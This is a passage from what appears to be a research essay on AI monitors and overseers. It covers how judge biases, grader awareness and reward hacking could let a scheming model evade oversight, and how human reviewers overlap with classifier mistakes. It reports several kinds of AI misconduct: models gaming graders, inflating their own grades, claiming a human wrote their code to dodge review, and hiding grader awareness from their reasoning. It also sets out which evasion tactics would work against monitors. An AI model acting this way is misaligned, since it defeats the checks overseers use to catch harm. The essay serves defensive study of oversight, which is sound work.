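A scheming model can make almost no use of position bias, because the overseer arranges the answers after the model has written them. Overseers can also neutralise the bias with little computation. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes the training of a model for Indian languages, arranged 16 answers to each prompt in a ring and had a judge compare each answer only with its two neighbours. This took 16 calls instead of the 120 needed for all pairs, and each answer appeared once in first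 place and once in second. A constant advantage for first place therefore helps every answer once and hurts it once. The bias can still make a single verdict wrong, since the judge sees each pair in only one order, but no answer gains overall.

Unlike the other biases, the preference for related models and the leniency within a shared conversation would benefit a scheming model without any action on its part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 shows how easily an overseer can create the conditions for the first. To check whether the model had deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the same family, score 780 transcripts. A researcher then read the five whose scores exceeded set limits. If the two models share a blind spot, any underperformance missed because of it would be in the other 775 transcripts.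 *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that agreement among evaluators from one family may reflect shared assumptions, but adds that this doesn't show the model to be unsafe.

A monitored model can also gain control over the setup when the overseer relies on what the model reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a case in which Claude tried to claim that a person had written its code, to avoid a second review. The case did not involve a biased judge, but it shows why an overseer should take facts such as authorship from the system's own records.

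### What a wrong guess costs

When a monitor reads a scheming model's prose, the model can choose its length and style. The effect of these choices is hard to predict, though, because it differs between judges and, for GPT-4o, between judging quality and judging safety.

In the worked example from the first section, nearly all of the model's advantage from using a bias comes from knowing how the monitor responds to it. A feature that lowers harmful scores by 0.5 raises the miss rate from 25% to 43%. If the model has the direction wrong and the feature raises its scores by 0.5, the miss rate drops to 12%. If the model picked the direction by tossing a coin, the average miss rate would be 28%, only slightly better for it than leaving the feature alone. If it guessed correctly 80% of the time, the average would be 37%.

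A scheming model can more easily guess which way its own account of its actions will shift a judge's suspicion. An innocent explanation will usually look less suspicious than an admission, whichever judge reads it. But the account has to match the commands and results in the transcript, and a false one is additional evidence against the model if somebody checks it.

### Evidence that models anticipate their graders

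Foreseeing a monitor's reaction requires three separate abilities. The model has to consider that something will grade its work, guess correctly what the grader rewards, and act on the guess. The evidence is strongest for the first ability and weakest for the second.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied "metagaming", their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. They followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its reinforcement learning (training that scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely), before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Metagaming in general also rose on capability tests. Longer reasoning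 doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming grew in at least one test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

o3's guesses about what was being rewarded were often poor. It considered a wider range of hypotheses as training went on, and in some alignment tests it could recognise the test and still conclude that following a dangerous instruction would be rewarded. Thinking about oversight can also help the overseer. In one published example, o3 decided to obey an instruction not to run code because it expected somebody to notice if it did.

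In ordinary use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These rates count only reasoning that the model wrote down. In a test about falsifying logs, written metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in reinforcement learning to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons or had stopped stating the old ones.

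*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a polemical essay on LessWrong, reviews the published transcripts and questions whether they show what OpenAI thinks they show. The essay is right that the label comes largely from another model's classification of strange and sometimes garbled text. Changing what the model believes about its grader and then observing what it does avoids much of this problem.

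Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, ran such an experiment at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority (users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law) wants the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Their measure is

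grader gap = share of outputs with the style when the grader wants it − share when the other authority wants it

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of 0, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points.

Several o3 checkpoints often sided with the grader over users or developers, and the gap tended to grow over training. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit its rewards. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The pattern also held for honesty. Whether the late o3 checkpoint kept a promise to a supervisor depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded, much more than it did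 for the early checkpoint.

This is good evidence that some models act on beliefs about their graders. It doesn't show whether they can work out a grader's preferences, because the experimenters supplied the beliefs. The o3 checkpoints also predate safety training. The definition of a grader in this work includes a monitor in deployment, but the reported tests didn't involve one.

Anthropic's two system cards add evidence from Claude. Early in training, Opus 4.8 sometimes listed in its reasoning what a grader would probably check, during tasks that never mentioned grading. Most of these guesses were about the content of the task, such as whether a post had to include a hashtag, so the model was closer to guessing an answer key than a bias. Anthropic saw no clear cases in the final model. In one later transcript, a version of the model without its usual safeguards went further and favoured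 a requirement it thought the grader could check over one it thought the grader couldn't.

Anthropic studied a somewhat different version of Mythos 5 on coding tasks in training, using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. The descriptions often mentioned a grader, even though the model's written text almost never did. Most of these mentions indicated a passive belief that a grader existed, but some indicated that the model was choosing actions to satisfy it. Because the tool can produce false descriptions, Anthropic compared its output with a second, simpler measurement of the same activity, and the two broadly agreed.

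Anthropic then suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded. The model became less likely to present small choices as judgment calls, praise its own conduct, or say it was following instructions, and its training reward fell. These habits are irrelevant features in the sense of the first premise, and they seem to depend partly on the model's representation of a grader. They are also superficial, and Anthropic found little sign of that representation in transcripts from internal deployment. When Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common, but grader awareness dropped only modestly. Something else must therefore contribute to the habits.

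None of these teams gave a model two versions of the same transcript and asked which one a particular monitor would find more suspicious. That would test the third premise directly. Training had rewarded the habits in Mythos 5, so foresight isn't needed to explain them.

### Training that selects for a judge's biases

If a judge's score is the reward, any feature that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not the model has any idea that there is a judge. Simple arithmetic shows how fast this can happen. Suppose 10% of a model's harmful transcripts carry the feature from the worked example, and each round of training eliminates exactly the harmful behaviour that the monitor flags. What survives is the share that the monitor missed, so

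odds of carrying the feature after k rounds = initial odds × (m₁/m₀)ᵏ

where m₁ and m₀ are the miss rates with the feature (43%) and without it (25%). The odds grow by a factor of 1.72 per round, and after four rounds about half of the remaining harmful transcripts carry the feature. Real training is more gradual, and it may remove the harmful behaviour altogether, which is the result developers hope for.

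Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this kind of selection in a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on instruction-following and health questions, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had one chosen feature, such as certain words, a fixed format, a phrase of blessing or self-praise. They recorded the judge's score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the model began to earn the bonus at the expense of the task.

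The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps. How soon it did so depended mostly on whether the feature already tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues express this as an odds ratio, which is above 1 when the feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones.

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began |
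|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.57 | 460 |

The same preference for certain words took 116 steps to exploit in one task and 460 in the other. Training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it appears in, so a feature that rarely appears in them takes longer to spread. In the two settings where the model didn't exploit the bias, the feature was probably too rare for the model to discover in time.

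Exploiting the bonus made the models worse at the task. On health questions, the model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus and 42.8 for the untrained one. In the instruction-following runs, the self-praising model scored 23.7 instead of 33.3 on a benchmark of instruction following, but its score on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark that uses a language-model judge, was two points higher than without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the same qualities that the training rewarded. However, the injected bias was large. The bonus was 0.5, equal to the ordinary score an answer needed to count as successful, and natural biases are usually much weaker.

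Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, asked which of a judge's errors carry over to questions outside the training set. In 814 runs, they trained two models of seven to eight billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Biases about the form of an answer carried over easily. In all eight runs that tested this, a grader that rewarded long answers made the models write longer answers to new questions. Errors about individual answers hardly carried over. A judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only three points more often on new ones.

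A judge's doubts about a whole category of answers also carried over to the model trained with it, and became stronger. One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. On questions not seen in training, the Llama model trained with it refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known before. Another judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present ones. Its student refused 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present ones. The judge's doubts about the two groups differed only in degree, but the student treated the difference as a rule. The student's overall accuracy and rate of "I don't know" were much like those of a model trained with equally strict random rejections.

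These results about training judges matter for a monitor when the developer trains on the monitor's own scores, or when the monitor shares the training judge's biases, which seems fairly common. In Yue and Vance's study, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three other judges, each from a different developer, also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges removed nearly as much of the category as a single judge did. But the judges were all small open models at a strict setting. At a more lenient setting, Llama lost about 40% of the former capitals with two of the judges and less than 10% with the other two.

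A habit that a model learns in this way usually appears in both harmless and harmful work, so resetting the monitor's threshold corrects for it. The habit does more damage if it becomes more common in harmful transcripts than in harmless ones. A scheming model might cause this difference on purpose, and training against the monitor's flags can cause it without the model intending it.

Training can also make a model lenient towards its own work. If a model's reward is the grade it gives itself, giving the top mark always earns more reward than grading imperfect work honestly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) derives this prediction and reports that models did inflate their grades. A monitor trained that way would be useless even if it had no intent to protect itself.

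It is surprisingly hard to keep graders away from the material that a monitor will later rely on. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's disclosure that graders had accidentally scored models' private reasoning in some training runs for recent models. OpenAI had to work out the effects afterwards, and its analysis included evidence that the mistake had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood mostly agreed with that analysis.

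### Removing the dependence

Overseers can remove the advantage a scheming model gets from a monitor's bias by making the monitor less biased or by removing the feature it favours from what it reads. Making the monitor less biased is difficult when other features can replace the one corrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias in the scorer used for training can shift training pressure onto another. A scorer that no longer rewards length may still reward a confident tone or agreement with the user, and the trained model will then show more of those.

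Corrections can also damage the judge. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of reducing a scorer's preference for length lowered its overall accuracy. Both methods more than doubled the scorer's failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Controlling the length of the model's reasoning caused similar problems in the Indian-language project. Rewarding the shortest reasoning drove the length to zero. A gentler penalty for being too long or too short cut the length by 60% but lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by more than 25 points. The project finally penalised length in one direction only.

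Developers can correct only the biases they have found. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which proposes training judges against specific biases, notes that one existing test collection has only 80 handmade items for six types of bias, or about 13 per type. A bias that changed one verdict in ten would affect one or two of those 13 items on average.

Removing the feature is more dependable where possible, for example by hiding the agent's prose from the monitor. Overseers have more reason to keep the model's account of its own actions than any other feature the model controls, because the account may contain an admission.

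### Few attempts, changing monitors and the risk of discovery

A scheming model in deployment has far less to learn from than a model in training. The models in the experiment by Wang and colleagues needed dozens to hundreds of training steps to exploit a large, simple bias, even with a score for every output. A deployed model may never see a suspicion score, and a single flag can end its access. A small advantage is also of limited use if the plan has several stages. In the worked example, the bias raises the chance that three harmful actions all go unflagged fivefold, from 1.6% to 8%, if the monitor's misses are independent. The monitor would still flag at least one of the actions 92% of the time.

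The objection is weaker if the model already knows about the monitor's biases. Research on judges' biases is public, so it may well be in the training text of new models. A model from the same family as the monitor can also roughly predict the monitor's reaction from its own, which is another reason to choose an unrelated monitor. Misses also aren't independent, because a monitor that misses an action due to a blind spot will probably miss it again.

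Monitors differ, and operators replace and update them. A scheming model that relies on general knowledge of judges therefore probably can't exploit length or style, because the direction of those effects varies so much. These differences and changes protect less against tendencies that judges share, such as the rejections in common that Yue and Vance found. They don't protect against an innocent-sounding explanation, which is likely to reassure most monitors to some degree.

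A monitor may detect a model's attempt to please it. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 was instructed to complete a harmful side task unnoticed. It succeeded in just over 1% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning and in 12% when it couldn't. These results favour monitors that read the reasoning, as long as models continue to write down what they are doing. One reason not to count on this is that a version of Mythos 5 left its awareness of the grader almost entirely out of its written reasoning.

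The feature can also give the model away, because a feature that is rare in ordinary work and common in harmful work is evidence of harm. Suppose that 100 of a million transcripts are harmful, and that the feature appears in all of them and in 1% of the harmless ones. About one in 100 transcripts with the feature is then harmful, compared with one in 10,000 overall. An overseer who knew about the feature could send the transcripts that have it to a stricter check. The model could try to avoid this by adding the feature to its harmless work too, but that would also lower the scores of harmless transcripts, and the overseer could restore the original error rates by lowering the threshold for transcripts with the feature.

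A scheming model's advantage from a judge's bias lasts only until the overseer learns which feature to look for. Overseers can count long answers, bullet points or apologies in ordinary traffic, but they can't count the model's false explanations of its own behavior in the same way, because those explanations may have nothing in common except being false.

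## Which biases human reviewers share

Operators often have a person check a monitor's work, either by reviewing what it let through or by deciding what to do about what it flagged. The person is most useful where the monitor is weakest. But a false explanation that causes the monitor to miss a problem may also reassure the person, and then the human check adds little.

Researchers have tested people and language-model judges side by side on only a few biases. For the others, the evidence about people comes from studies of code review, job appraisals and visual search, tasks that only partly resemble reading an agent's transcript.

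### Formatting

Guiming Chen and colleagues made an early direct comparison of human and model judges in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a work on how judges justify their verdicts, reports that the comparison found three weaknesses: overlooking false statements, trusting signs of authority and favouring attractive formatting. The comparison used models that are now out of date, so it is mainly of historical interest.

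Soumik checked whether people share the judges' preference for markdown. Soumik and one volunteer compared 30 pairs, each with the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and chose the version they would rather read and use. The five judges compared the same pairs.

| | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Markdown share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soumik and the volunteer | 57% | 43% | 57% |
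| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |

The last column is recalculated without ties. The two people never declared a tie, but Llama did on about seven pairs, which makes its preference look milder than it was. Without ties, GPT-4o matches the two people and Llama is as one-sided as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

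The human sample had only two readers, one of whom designed the experiment, and Soumik's margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way can't account for that. Soumik excluded a third volunteer, who had picked the first response all 30 times. One reader chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, when chance would give 50%. The result is enough to make a rate of 97% look excessive, but it is weak evidence of how much people in general like markdown.

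There is somewhat better evidence that format doesn't distract people when they judge harm. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote harmful answers as stories, one safety judge missed far more of them, but the human labels hardly changed. A person checking that judge's work would probably have caught most of the extra misses. The apology test, in which some judges rated an answer safer merely because it opened with an apology, doesn't seem to have been tried on people.

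### Length and the order of two answers

People tend to choose longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) tests systems that answer spoken questions aloud. It kept 1,602 comparisons by people recruited through a public link and a crowdwork site, and collected similar comparisons from three models. The table gives net preferences, the share of comparisons that one kind of answer won minus the share it lost.

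| Evaluator | Net preference for the top answer | Net preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | −1.8 points | +12.9 points |
| GPT-4o Realtime | +2.9 | +14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.7 | +4.1 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | −3.0 | +17.3 |

These figures don't support the claim in *MTalk-Bench* that the models' length bias is substantially greater than people's. The human preference for longer answers could plausibly lie anywhere from 7 to 19 points, a range that includes two of the models' preferences, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference was much weaker than people's. The comparison also doesn't separate length from quality. Extremely short answers did badly in this benchmark, so people and models may both have had good reason to prefer some of the longer ones.

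Only Gemini 2.5 Pro had a statistically significant preference for a position. The human result is consistent with no position bias, but also with a preference of up to seven points for the bottom answer, so it doesn't show that people are less sensitive to order than the other two models.

People and models seem to differ more when they rate how wordy a text is. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 2,500 chatbot responses on five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The models' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The models apparently treat "verbose" as meaning "long", whereas a person may not call a long answer wordy if the content needed the length. Part of the gap is probably noise, because each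 response received only about three human ratings and random disagreement lowers a correlation. The ratings also show only whether readers notice length, so they can't establish whether people or models reward it.

### The last file in a code review

A reviewer of an agent's work reads a sequence of actions rather than comparing two answers. Code review is a closer human parallel, because tools such as GitHub list the changed files alphabetically and most reviewers start at the top.

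Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, ran an experiment with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Each reviewed a code change made up of five short files, not knowing that two of the files each contained a planted bug. One bug was a condition that left out a case described in the documentation. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program run on into the wrong branch. For 56 participants, the file with the incomplete condition came first and the file with the missing "break" came last. For the other 50, these two files swapped places.

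| Planted bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Left-out case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Reviewers' odds of finding the left-out case were 64% lower when it came last. (Odds are the chance of finding the bug divided by the chance of missing it. The detection rate itself fell by less, from 61% to 36%.) The difference for the missing "break" wasn't statistically significant.

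The difference between the position effects for the two kinds of bug could be due to chance, so the results don't show that position matters for only one kind. Every participant had one bug in the first file and one in the last, so the two halves of the experiment can be combined. Of the 50 participants who found exactly one bug, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

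The participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most denied that position had affected them (73% for the left-out case and 76% for the missing "break"). Developers seem to see the problem more readily in general than in their own work. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) summarises an earlier survey of 1,355 developers, in which 64% worried that the default file order might make them miss bugs.

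Rahman and colleagues then looked for the effect in real projects, using 330,343 proposed changes. Among files in first position, 56.7% later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% in position 30. The difference is small for such a long list, and order may not be the cause, because a file can only be thirtieth in a very large change. The number of files had a clearer effect on attention. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving any comment by 8.7%, so nine more files would cut them by more than half.

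Comments are an imperfect sign of effective review. Rahman and colleagues found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a later fix, perhaps because difficult files attract both comments and bugs. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a remedy, which is to show reviewers the most problematic files first. This led 29 expert reviewers to write 23% more comments and to identify the places that needed attention somewhat more accurately, but it is unknown whether they prevented more bugs.

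People and monitors therefore both lose track of material as a review gets longer, though perhaps in different places. The monitors in *Classifier Context Rot* did worst on material in the middle of a long transcript. The human experiment put bugs only in the first or fifth file, so it couldn't have shown whether people also do worst in the middle. It also used five files of about 50 lines each, while an agent's transcript can be longer than most people could read in a working day.

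### Confident tone

A confident tone makes people less likely to notice factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under instructions that the human raters never saw. Some instructions asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, others for a cautious and uncertain one. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality, another marked specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive the text was. The three groups covered 1,500 outputs in total.

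An instruction to sound confident might also change how many errors a model makes, so the three researchers checked a subset of 300 outputs themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less.

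Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), but this doesn't establish that people reward the tone, because better answers may come across as more assertive. The error counts are stronger evidence, although they depend on checks by Hosking and colleagues, who concede that these aren't strictly unbiased.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* cites a result by Lee and others that seems to conflict with this finding. They found that language-model judges penalised expressions of uncertainty but people did not. The two findings may be compatible, because Hosking and colleagues' instruction to be cautious did much more than add a few hedging words. It also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The main analysis left refusals out, but the remaining answers were probably more evasive too.

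One fault can also lower reviewers' ratings of unrelated qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request. Being irrelevant does not make an answer's facts less true, but the crowdworkers marked these answers as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions. They seem to have judged the individual qualities from an overall impression. Wahi's code judge made a similar mistake in the other direction when it praised the robustness of tidy code that would eventually crash.

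Models may have learned part of their bias toward confidence from people. Llama 2, which Meta trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it covers only a handful of models. If the finding holds, a judge trained on human preferences could learn to favor the same assertive tone that misleads the people who supplied those preferences.

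### One's own work and the stakes for others

Khullar and colleagues compare models' leniency towards their own actions with two human tendencies. One is escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students playing an executive gave more money to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. The other is choice-supportive memory. Mara Mather and colleagues reported in 2000 that people later attributed more good features to the options they had chosen than to those they had rejected.

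Neither experiment asked people how risky or correct their own finished action was, so neither gives a human figure to compare with the models' drop in AUROC. The causes may also differ, since a person who backed the wrong division has a reputation to defend. A closer test would have programmers rate their own patches just after writing them, and again, unlabelled and mixed with others' work, once the programmers no longer recognise them.

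Software teams already act as though this bias exists when they have someone other than the author review a change. Judging an action in a fresh context copies part of this practice, but a colleague also brings different knowledge, which a fresh copy of the same model doesn't.

Model judges' preference for text by related models has no obvious human equivalent. Recruiters with an affinity bias favor candidates whose background and manner resemble their own, whereas models may favor related models' text partly because its wording is more predictable to them. The studies of self-preference and family preference described earlier used people to measure quality and did not test whether people prefer their own kind of text.

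Many studies of job appraisals have examined how stakes affect human ratings. In 1997, Jawahar and Williams combined 22 studies and found that ratings were about a third of a standard deviation higher when they were used for administrative purposes such as pay and promotion than when they were used for research or staff development. In the normal model of the worked example, a shift of that size in the harmful scores would raise the miss rate from 25% to 37%.

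Supervisors have reasons for leniency that transcript reviewers lack, such as having to work with the person afterwards. The appraisal studies don't cover stakes for outsiders. It is unknown whether a notice of wide deployment would make people more lenient, as it did the language-model judges tested by Gupta and colleagues.

### Rare targets, fatigue and routine approval

Some failures mainly affect human reviewers. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a target, much as airport screeners search bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If rarity only made them more willing to answer "no", the increase in misses is equivalent to raising the threshold by about 0.95 standard deviations in the normal model, nearly twice the shift in the worked example. Harmful actions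 by agents are usually much rarer than one in a hundred.

A monitor that reads each transcript in a new context can't become less vigilant after many harmless transcripts, as a human reviewer can, because its context doesn't include the earlier ones. The closest effect in models is the loss of accuracy when harmless text surrounds a harmful action within one transcript.

Human reviewers also seem to become less careful with repetition. The 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

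In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. Its earlier engineering post gave 93% and described users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of all requests. The experiment with the planted command is much better evidence, because the right answer there was always to refuse.

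Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. When users have turned off these requests, the realistic alternative to a monitor is no check at all.

### One mistake in every copy

Human reviewers differ from one another more than copies of a monitor do, because the copies all have the same weights and usually the same prompt. If one copy classifies a certain kind of command as harmless, nearly all the others will too, apart from some random variation between runs.

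The rates from Anthropic's experiment illustrate the difference. Suppose the same dangerous command comes up in many separate sessions. People refuse it 13.6% of the time, independently of one another. The monitor misses 11% of dangerous commands, and if it misses this one, it misses it every time. The table gives the chance that the command has gone through in every session so far.

| Sessions in which the command has come up | Different people | Copies of one monitor |
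|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 11% |
| 5 | 48% | 11% |
| 15 | 11% | 11% |
| 30 | 1% | 11% |

After 30 sessions, somebody has almost certainly noticed the command, even though each person was quite careless, but by then people have let it run about 26 times. Diversity among reviewers is better for discovering a problem than for preventing it, and the discovery is only useful if the person who refuses the command also reports it.

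When many users run copies of the same model, one correction reaches all of them once somebody has found the mistake, whereas training one human reviewer does nothing for the others. After Apollo Research shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, the company gave its classifier more information about the environment it was protecting. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the classifier then caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

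People's mistakes aren't fully independent either. By default, everyone who reviews a change on GitHub sees the same file last. The crowdworkers in the study of confident tone also erred in the same direction, so averaging over more of them wouldn't have removed the bias.

### Whether a person and a monitor correct each other

Suppose a monitor misses 25% of harmful actions and a person misses 40%. The person also reviews every action, and either can block it. If their mistakes are independent, 25% × 40% = 10% of harmful actions get through.

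If some actions are hard for both, the person will miss more than 40% of the ones that the monitor missed. Say the person misses 70% of those. Then 25% × 70% = 17.5% get through, although neither reviewer has become any worse overall. (For the person's total to remain 40%, they must miss only 30% of the actions that the monitor caught.)

A common arrangement is to show a human reviewer only what the monitor flagged and let them dismiss false alarms. An action then gets through if the monitor misses it or the reviewer dismisses the flag.

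| | Independent mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Person's miss rate on actions the monitor missed | 40% | 70% |
| Person's miss rate on actions the monitor caught | 40% | 30% |
| Gets through if either can block | 10% | 17.5% |
| Gets through if the person must confirm each flag | 55% | 47.5% |

Requiring confirmation saves users from many false alarms, but it can only add to the monitor's misses. The figures in the last row are probably too pessimistic, because harmful actions are more common among flagged items than in ordinary traffic, and Wolfe's results suggest that people miss fewer targets when targets are common.

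When a monitor and a human reviewer share a bias, they miss more of the same harmful actions. Suppose a confident false explanation in harmful transcripts lowers the monitor's suspicion by half a standard deviation, raising its miss rate from 25% to 43%. If the explanation doesn't affect the person, who misses 40%, then 17% of these transcripts get past both. If it lowers the person's suspicion by the same amount, the person's miss rate rises to 60%, and 26% get past both. If people really lack the bias towards markdown, it would do less damage in a system with a human check than a bias towards confidence.

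Anthropic's experiment is a rare measurement of the overlap, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. The company reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier had allowed. The number of commands both allowed and the number both blocked can be calculated from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
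|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those the classifier had allowed. If their mistakes were independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance if the 1,053 commands were all different. The evidence is weaker if Anthropic repeatedly used a small set of commands, because one dangerous command that looked ordinary could account for many of the shared mistakes.

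The classifier alone let 11.0% of the commands through, and the classifier together with the testers would have let through 10.4%. These testers were almost useless as a second check because they caught few commands, and the classifier had already caught most of those. The overlap could arise without a shared bias, since some dangerous commands look less dangerous than others to any reader.

### Seeing the monitor's verdict first

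Both worked examples assume that the reviewer judges without knowing the monitor's verdict. In practice, reviewers often see the verdict first and may defer to it.

Deference alone can produce the overlap in the worked example. Suppose a reviewer accepts the monitor's "safe" without further thought in half of the cases and judges the rest independently with a miss rate of 40%. The reviewer then misses 50% + 50% × 40%, or 70%, of the actions that the monitor missed.

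In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms much less accurately when suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system were wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists chose the right category for only about 46% of the images when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. For the inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 20% and 80%. The radiologists were choosing among several categories, so these percentages don't carry over to approving an agent's commands.

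Earlier comments do not always narrow a reviewer's attention. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Spadini and colleagues showed code reviewers an existing comment that pointed out one bug. The comment reminded reviewers of a kind of bug they usually don't look for, and they didn't overlook other kinds. Spadini and colleagues had expected them to look for more bugs of the same kind and overlook the rest.

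A flag and an all-clear may therefore affect reviewers differently. The comment in Spadini's experiment was correct and gave reviewers something specific to check, whereas a monitor's "safe" verdict gives a reviewer nothing to check and a reason to stop. An operator could show the reviewer the monitor's flags, with reasons, but withhold its all-clears until the reviewer has decided. This works only for items the reviewer was going to review anyway, since an attentive reviewer can infer the monitor's verdict from the absence of a flag.

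### People and models at spotting agents' misconduct

A comparison from real use also favours the classifier, but it is harder to interpret than the experiment with planted commands. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

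Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience and in the work they were doing. The sample contained only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode, the percentages would differ even if the amount of harm were the same in both. The grader was itself a model, so it might have favoured another model's decisions.

Careful reviewers with something to lose are probably much better at catching overeager actions than paid testers in an artificial environment. Anthropic built its collection of real overeager actions partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people working on their own systems do catch such actions. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the actions the classifier missed had been stopped by an employee, but it accepts that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards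 for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

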